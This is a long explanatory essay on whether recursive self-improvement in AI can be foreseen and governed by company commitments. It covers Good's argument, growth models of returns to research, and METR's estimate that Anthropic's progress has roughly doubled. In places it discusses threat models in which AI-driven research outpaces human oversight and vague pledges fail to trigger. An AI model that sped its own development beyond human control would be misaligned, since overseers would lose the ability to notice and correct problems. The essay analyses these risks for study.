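# Whether Recursive Self-Improvement Can Be Foreseen and Governed by Company Commitments

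## What recursive self-improvement is, and the question about company promises

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then help develop even better ones. For decades it was a thought experiment. Today Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use their own models to write research code and run experiments for the next generation. Both companies have published figures on how much of that work the models do, and both have said what they would do if the process became dangerous.

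There are two main reasons to worry about recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that people may understand and control AI research less as AI does more of it, and that faster progress leaves them less time to notice a problem and step in. Recursive self-improvement is also attractive, because an AI system that can do research on AI could also do research on AI safety, medicine and much else.

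### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version in a paper that people often cite under the year 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
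3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, and better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same again, and so could its successor.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). That forecast was wrong, but this is weak evidence about whether the mechanism is sound.

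Today's debate is mostly about the move from step four to step five. If a machine really is better than people at everything, it is better at designing machines; that much follows from the definition. But a chain of ever better machines need not explode. Each generation might add less than the one before, because the easy discoveries have gone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the issue as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for the number of new infections each case causes. Above one, a gain in research ability leads to larger gains in later cycles. Below one, the gains die away. On this account the turning point depends on how fast AI improves research compared with how fast research gets harder, and no particular level of intelligence marks it. (The growth models that try to estimate this balance are a subject of their own.)

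Today's systems also differ from the finished ultraintelligent machine that Good began with, because they do some parts of research very well and others badly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that AI research could speed up substantially before anyone has fully automated it. METR thought Anthropic's argument had missed this possibility.

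The word "self" also misleads people because it suggests one program rewriting its own code, which is possible but not required. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the improving system as an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The system is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to its capacity for further improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a similar distinction to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who separated getting better at a task from getting better at improving. Learning to find out why a training run crashed probably makes a model more useful to the people building its successor, while learning to write better poetry probably does not.

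### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developer starts with pretraining, in which engineers feed a very large neural network enormous amounts of text and code and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. A scoring program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The company's own staff then start using the model, a stage called internal deployment, and finally the company releases it to customers.

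Real development is messier than this sequence. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warns that even the familiar split between pretraining and what follows it oversimplifies training. Testing also happens throughout. Still, the rough sequence shows that the loop closes at internal deployment. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin using new models before the public can. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher jumped in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled in September. If he is right, Astra was helping with OpenAI's research for about a month before outsiders could use it, and a promise that covers only public release would not have applied during that month.

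AI research needs labour, computing power, data and ideas. The labour includes what Toner and colleagues call research scientist tasks, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting odd results, and research engineer tasks, such as writing code and keeping experiments running. AI can do some of both. It can also help with data. One company employee at their workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made alone. Ideas are harder to assess, because their value often becomes clear only after someone has run the experiment.

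Better software can use existing chips more efficiently, but a thousand extra AI researchers would still have to share those chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on the company's own use of AI agents, describes computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other limits fall away. It also describes research as a sequence of steps: designing an improvement, writing the tests for it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching the bugs and getting the winning idea into a core training run. Speeding up one step helps only until another step becomes the slowest.

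### Four degrees of automation

AI can do varying amounts of this work, which is easier to see by following one research task from start to finish. Suppose a team suspects that its reinforcement learning wastes computing power because the model keeps training on tasks it has already mastered. The team wants a better method for choosing the training tasks.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do |
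|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Finds earlier work, suggests lines of code, explains an error message | Have the idea, design the experiment, write and run most of it, judge the result |
| AI doing assigned tasks | Writes the new selection method and runs the comparison the researcher asked for | Choose the idea, specify the experiment and the measure of success, check the work, pick the next step |
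| AI leading projects under supervision | Starts from "make practice more efficient", proposes several methods, tests them and recommends one | Set the goal and budget, correct the course, approve the change before it enters the main training run |
| Full RSI | Identifies practice as the weak spot, fixes it, trains its successor with the fix and moves to the next problem | Nothing that the work depends on, though they may still monitor it |

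The degrees roughly follow Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5, with AI that "assists" at level 2, "collaborates" at 3, "leads" at 4 and is "autonomous" at 5. However, Epoch AI rates individual tasks, while full RSI requires AI to handle the whole chain of tasks, including choosing what to work on. A company could hand the overnight monitoring of training runs entirely to AI and still be far from full RSI. Epoch AI also concedes that its ratings are subjective, and that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

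Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a good example of an assigned task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the scoring method, and Claude repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person working for four to eight hours would make it roughly 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how slow the starting code was.

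The same post describes an AI-led project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with each other. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This was real research, but the conditions were unusually convenient because most research problems do not come with a way to score the results.

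A single company can have several of these degrees at once. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but that no measured area was fully autonomous. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. OpenAI still describes that researcher as working under human supervision, so building it would not achieve full RSI.

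People still mostly choose the goals. Anthropic found that in coding sessions with Claude, including those outside AI research, people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Sceptics can fairly reply that choosing the right problem is the hard part of science. A Princeton-led study, which a Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE summarises, found that leading agents could do the engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. Anthropic accepts that this gap is real, but argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so researchers who spend their time only on setting direction would still get much more done.

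### One term, several definitions

The companies do not mean the same thing by RSI. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI's September post uses the terms "RSI", "rapid RSI" and "aligned, full RSI" without defining any of them, and Willison remarked that it does not even spell out the acronym. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as writing elsewhere that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Elon Musk said in March that each model at his company xAI "is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated.

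According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others count only full autonomy. Researchers differ too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the broad sense, in which AI helps with its own research and development and the resulting systems help more. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves the term "full RSI" for the limiting case in which no person takes part.

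The definition matters a great deal once a company makes a promise. Suppose it promises to stop "if RSI begins". On the broadest definition, it should have stopped years ago, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press, which wrote the Los Angeles Times article. On the narrowest definition, the promise wouldn't apply until no people were involved in the process, so the company could avoid triggering it forever by keeping one manager to approve work that nobody has time to read. And if METR is right that research can speed up well before full automation, much of the danger might arrive before the promise applied.

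A usable promise therefore has to specify a degree of automation or a rate of progress, what share of the research it applies to, and who measures it. "Human involvement" alone is too vague, because it covers both someone who picks the research goals and someone who clicks "approve".

### Three claims to test

The hope that companies can foresee RSI and govern it through their own commitments depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two were true.

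1. People can see the process coming in time.
2. One company's promise can hold it.
3. Competition does not undo the promise.

The first claim depends on the warning coming "in time", which means early enough to respond. A company that needs six months to secure its systems gains little from three months' warning. Good evidence for the claim would be measurements that change before the speed-up begins, or forecasters with a record of getting the timing right. Toner and colleagues are not optimistic. The experts at their workshop disagreed about how AI research works, so the same new data could fit either a coming explosion or a plateau. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise reports that researchers remain divided on the timing of an explosion and on whether one is possible at all.

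Testing the second claim means comparing what companies have committed to with what they did. The commitments are mainly in frontier safety policies, which are published documents that name dangerous capabilities and the company's response to them. OpenAI, for instance, says it will slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but this leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as sufficient. Even a sincere promise can fail if its trigger is vague or if the company cannot tell that it has reached the trigger.

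The Reuters explainer reports that many researchers see competition among developers as a prisoner's dilemma in which each might prefer that all of them slow down, but any one that slows alone risks falling behind. Toner and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even where they dislike the consequences. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would do little except change who is in front. It says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

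Some critics doubt that even this much is sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that he did not think Anthropic's post was a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway. Outsiders can test a company's motives less easily than its conduct. They can look at occasions when keeping a promise would have meant losing its lead, and check whether the company kept the promise and whether its rivals carried on.

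## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up research faster than the research gets harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky saw this as the key issue in Good's argument. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, roughly how much more intelligent a machine becomes by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. Economists have long studied a similar problem in ordinary technologies, and most recent work on RSI adapts their growth models.

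### A data centre full of AI researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In their example, a data centre's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two.

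Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone. Two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write. Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, even though the workforce also doubles each time.

Now suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish their three papers in a month and a half, and four finish the next batch in a little over a month. The research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The intervals shrink so quickly that they add up to only eight months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress. That is impossible in reality, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, though they see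 no good reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

### The growth model

The standard equation replaces the papers with continuous quantities:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · L^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

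The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.7, they make only about 1.6 times as much, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

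Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

L depends on hiring while people do the research. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The ratio is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so if that effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. People can therefore try to estimate r from history, before AI has taken over the research.

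If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.4. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7. Each doubling of A then divides the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes 23% longer.

Progress that fades can still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. With duplicated work left out (λ = 1), each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think this is very roughly what better software, better chips and higher spending now achieve together in a year, and it would happen when AI could already do all AI research. So there is reason to worry about the first year even if r is below 1.

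### Why small changes in r matter

The table assumes that AI takes over all the research when software efficiency is doubling in one month. It then applies the equation from that point, with λ fixed at 0.7 and r held constant.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings after 3 months | Doublings after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 6% longer | 2.9 | 9.5 |
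| 1.0 | Same length | 3.0 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 4% shorter | 3.1 | 16.5 |
| 1.4 | 13% shorter | 3.5 | No limit after about 8 months |

The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 matter most. After three months they differ by about a quarter of a doubling, which measurement error could easily hide. After a year, software has improved about 700-fold with r at 0.9 and about 95,000-fold with r at 1.1. Before the end of the second year, the equation with r at 1.1 also gives infinite progress, while the one with r at 0.9 is still slowing down. It would be much better to know r beforehand, because anyone who waits for the first few months of data to decide whether to worry may not be able to tell these cases apart.

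The bottom of the table is not a literal prediction, because r has to fall as software approaches its limits. Toby Ord raises a more basic objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He argues that growth towards infinity is harder to reach than these economic models imply, because it requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

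This matters because training a frontier model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, also need no long training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. This seems plausible for the first few cycles, but less so for the limit Ord is writing about, where each cycle has to take almost no time. But the first few cycles are what matter to a company deciding whether to slow down.

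### The work that AI cannot do yet

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. Until then, the remaining human work limits the gain. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI can do eight weeks' worth of the tasks ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two don't change, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and the overall speed-up is about 3.6x. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then:

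overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With p at 80%, even infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of only 5x. Raising p to 95% while keeping the tenfold speed gives about 6.9x. The size of the leftover share therefore matters more than how fast AI does the rest. A company could also see modest gains for years and then a large jump as AI learned the last few tasks.

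The same arithmetic applies to software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. As that part gets cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further improvements to the first barely reduce the total. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the easy improvements run out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, mention another source of delay, the difficulty of fitting AI into real work, but still think at least some speed-up is plausible.

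### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

How much a fixed stock of chips holds back a growing number of AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, usually written σ (sigma). It measures how much a company changes the mix of the two when their relative price changes. If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, the company uses about 2% more labour per unit of computing power. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in a fixed ratio, like drivers and lorries, where extra drivers are useless without extra lorries.

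Economists often write the combined research effort R as:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is the computing power available for experiments. The halves give labour and experiments equal weight, for illustration only. If both start at one unit and labour then grows without limit while E stays fixed, research effort can never more than double when σ is 0.5. The ceiling is 16 times the starting level when σ is 0.8 and 512 times when it is 0.9. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. A fairly small difference in σ can therefore determine whether a compute bottleneck stops the loop almost at once or hardly matters.

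Nobody has a good estimate of σ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from variation in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing power. If developers shift heavily towards whichever input gets cheaper, each can probably substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive, both because of the quality of the data and because it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as the final training runs get bigger.

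Fixed hardware is less of a problem if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, because efficient software lets them run those experiments with little computing power. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also expect AI researchers to catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result.

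However, past software progress took place while computing power was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale. Some of the best ideas may work only on larger machines, so developers with a fixed stock of chips could run out of useful ideas. Cunningham and colleagues partially answer this concern by suggesting that researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because their computing budgets kept growing, and that they might look for different ones if those budgets were fixed. That is possible, but researchers have had little reason to pursue that kind of progress, so past progress is weak evidence of how fast it would go.

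Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. They admit that this would be expensive, and suggest that companies could instead ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Data may run short too. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI can already produce many mathematics problems, keep the ones with verified answers and train on them. This works much less well where answers are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore take seriously a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at coding, mathematics and improving its own algorithms while its broader abilities lag.

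### What the estimates of r show

Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r on several fields. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and it did similar analyses for four other kinds of software. Eth and Davidson added a rough figure for algorithms in general by comparing a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

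| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but none is for large language models. Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis in which r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. They then raise their best guess to about 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out some improvements made after pretraining and some entirely new abilities. Accounting for either could as much as double r. Finally, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came with growing hardware and their scenario holds hardware fixed.

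The last range applies to a loop that runs on software alone, and it extends above and below the threshold. The adjustments rest on judgement, and each is large enough to turn a runaway loop into a fading one or the reverse. Eth and Davidson are fairly open about this, and conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it.

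In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) build a model that combines r with the initial speed-up from full automation, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from many researchers working in parallel. A summary from Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These figures assume that AI has already automated AI research, so they don't forecast when an explosion would happen. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

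Cunningham and colleagues estimate r differently, counting computing power as a research input alongside people. This matters because both have grown quickly. By their rough figures, software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. The growth rates are equal, so r is 1.

That result is much less certain than it looks, because r depends on the rate of software progress, and Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate. If research inputs still triple each year, progress of 2.5x a year gives an r of about 0.8, while 3.5x gives about 1.1. The highest estimate on their list, 10x a year for the whole process of building a model, gives about 2.1.

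### Whether today's loop can sustain itself

AI does not yet do all the research, so research effort does not double whenever software efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues instead use two measurable responses: how much a model's capabilities rise when its software becomes more efficient, and how much more research gets done when capabilities rise. They multiply the two responses and r together. If the product is above 1, the loop is self-sustaining, so progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power stopped growing.

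Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Judging from past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, they find that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Compounded over 4.5 points, that is roughly a doubling, the same condition as in the data centre example, where the workforce has to double each time software efficiency does.

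To estimate the figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By the end, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9% per point. On these numbers, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, which is not yet enough for the loop to sustain itself.

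The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would give only about 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' speed does.

Other errors could mean that the loop is stronger than estimated. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the benefit per point has been rising. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would also drop from 15% to about 7%, and the fourfold figure would clear it. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak is a reasonable central guess, but changing one disputed input is enough to reverse it. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on an earlier version of the paper, Whitfill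 and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Progress can still accelerate when the loop is below the threshold, because the test holds human labour and computing power fixed, while real companies keep buying chips. METR recently found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is therefore compatible with a loop that could not sustain itself. Critics mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, make the related point that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

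### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. The main figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a gap of a little under twofold, but they assume the generous fourfold uplift. Using METR's survey figures in the same formula gives a gap of roughly 3.5 to 7 times, which is much closer to Naam's estimate.

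Naam relies partly on OpenAI's data about its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam estimates from Epoch AI's index that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach the same success rate on METR's benchmark for tasks of about four hours, which are 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for this difference to explain fully.

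This is good evidence that full RSI is not here yet, and a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as measures of real research. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes could still save its supervisor most of the day. The strength of the loop depends on how much more research gets done with each better model, which a success rate for unaided work doesn't measure.

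Naam also argues from diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog as Naam's essay, adds a similar argument from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth model, this only means that β is above zero. Eth and Davidson assume this too, and in their runaway example each doubling still takes 50% more papers than the last. The sceptics need the stronger claim that β is larger than λ, or that a bottleneck such as computing power holds the loop back.

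Naam's point that faster progress will need ever more chips and money is harder to dismiss, although better AI can also help provide both. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds loops in which AI designs better chips and helps manufacture them. If software improvements alone can't make progress accelerate, these loops still could, but factories take time to build, so people would probably have more warning.

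The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about the software loop. The same blog post quotes him arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good, where a tireless system can pick a lot of low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) use almost the same image for a more sceptical view in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches.

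METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR estimated the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. Cunningham and colleagues say the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

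So agents seem to run out of easy ideas, at least on a task where people had already found most of them. But this measures what happens when a company spends more on the same model, while RSI depends on what the next model can do. Naam is probably right if each new generation gets stuck at about the same point, but the levelling-off is much less reassuring if each one can carry on from where the last one stopped. METR could find out which happens by repeating the test with every new model from the same starting point.

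## How the speed-up is measured inside companies

Outsiders have little way to tell how much more research a company gets done with each better model. They rarely learn how many people or chips went into a model, and companies choose which of their own figures to publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records and reach its own conclusions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

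METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

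The records covered far more than companies normally show anyone. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes the assessment at length, lists among them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also saw which staff Anthropic credited with which improvements. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to share relevant information.

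METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. It could therefore question how Anthropic interpreted the scores, but had to take the scores themselves as given.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of those models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR could place such a model on a timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

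METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. Most of the team held this view, but some disagreed. The conclusion rests partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish. Outsiders can follow the benchmark analysis best.

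### Measuring a change of pace

The analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because a test that challenges this year's models would have defeated almost every model from 2024, while a test that separated the 2024 models is now too easy. An index deals with this by estimating two things together: how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch AI's index uses roughly this formula:

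expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise once capability passes difficulty. If *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model scores 73% when its capability is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 95% when it is 30 points above, and 98% when it is 40 points above. The last ten points of capability add only three percentage points to the score. This is a problem for measuring the newest models because, as Bot Mutiny notes, models have come close to the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

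Once every model is on the same scale, an analyst can plot capability against date and compare the slope before and after a chosen date. METR chose October 2025. Anthropic had earlier estimated its own trend at about 13.6 points a year by fitting a line through eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. If that was the old rate, a rate 1.9 times as fast would be about 26 points a year.

| What the estimate covers | Acceleration |
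|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's alternative choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

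The unreleased models help to distinguish a lasting change in slope from a single jump. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 7. The company gains 21 points that year, which looks like a 1.5x acceleration. But if progress then returns to 14 points a year, the underlying rate never changed. The theory of RSI predicts a lasting change, so a single jump would be little evidence about the feedback loop.

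Until recently, it was reasonable to interpret the speed-up as a one-time jump. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above it. This is weak evidence that the pace had returned to normal, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not advance Anthropic's frontier. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued as before. Brinsa reports that newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. Anyone without access to those models would have had to wait for Anthropic to release them, if it ever did.

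The confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and takes for granted which models belong in the analysis and how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The distribution of difficulty affects the spacing of the capability scale. A 10-point gain may not mean the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top, because the analyst has to infer how much harder the hardest tasks are. If they are much harder than the rest, recent gains count for more and the slope gets steeper. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

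At 1.1x there would be almost no speed-up to explain, so the benchmark scores alone can't establish whether Anthropic has doubled its pace. METR's overall judgement is firmer than this range because it also draws on the internal evidence. But that judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result, so it can't rule out the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

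### Why including other developers lowers the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4x. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as 17 months did before, which is well short of a doubling.

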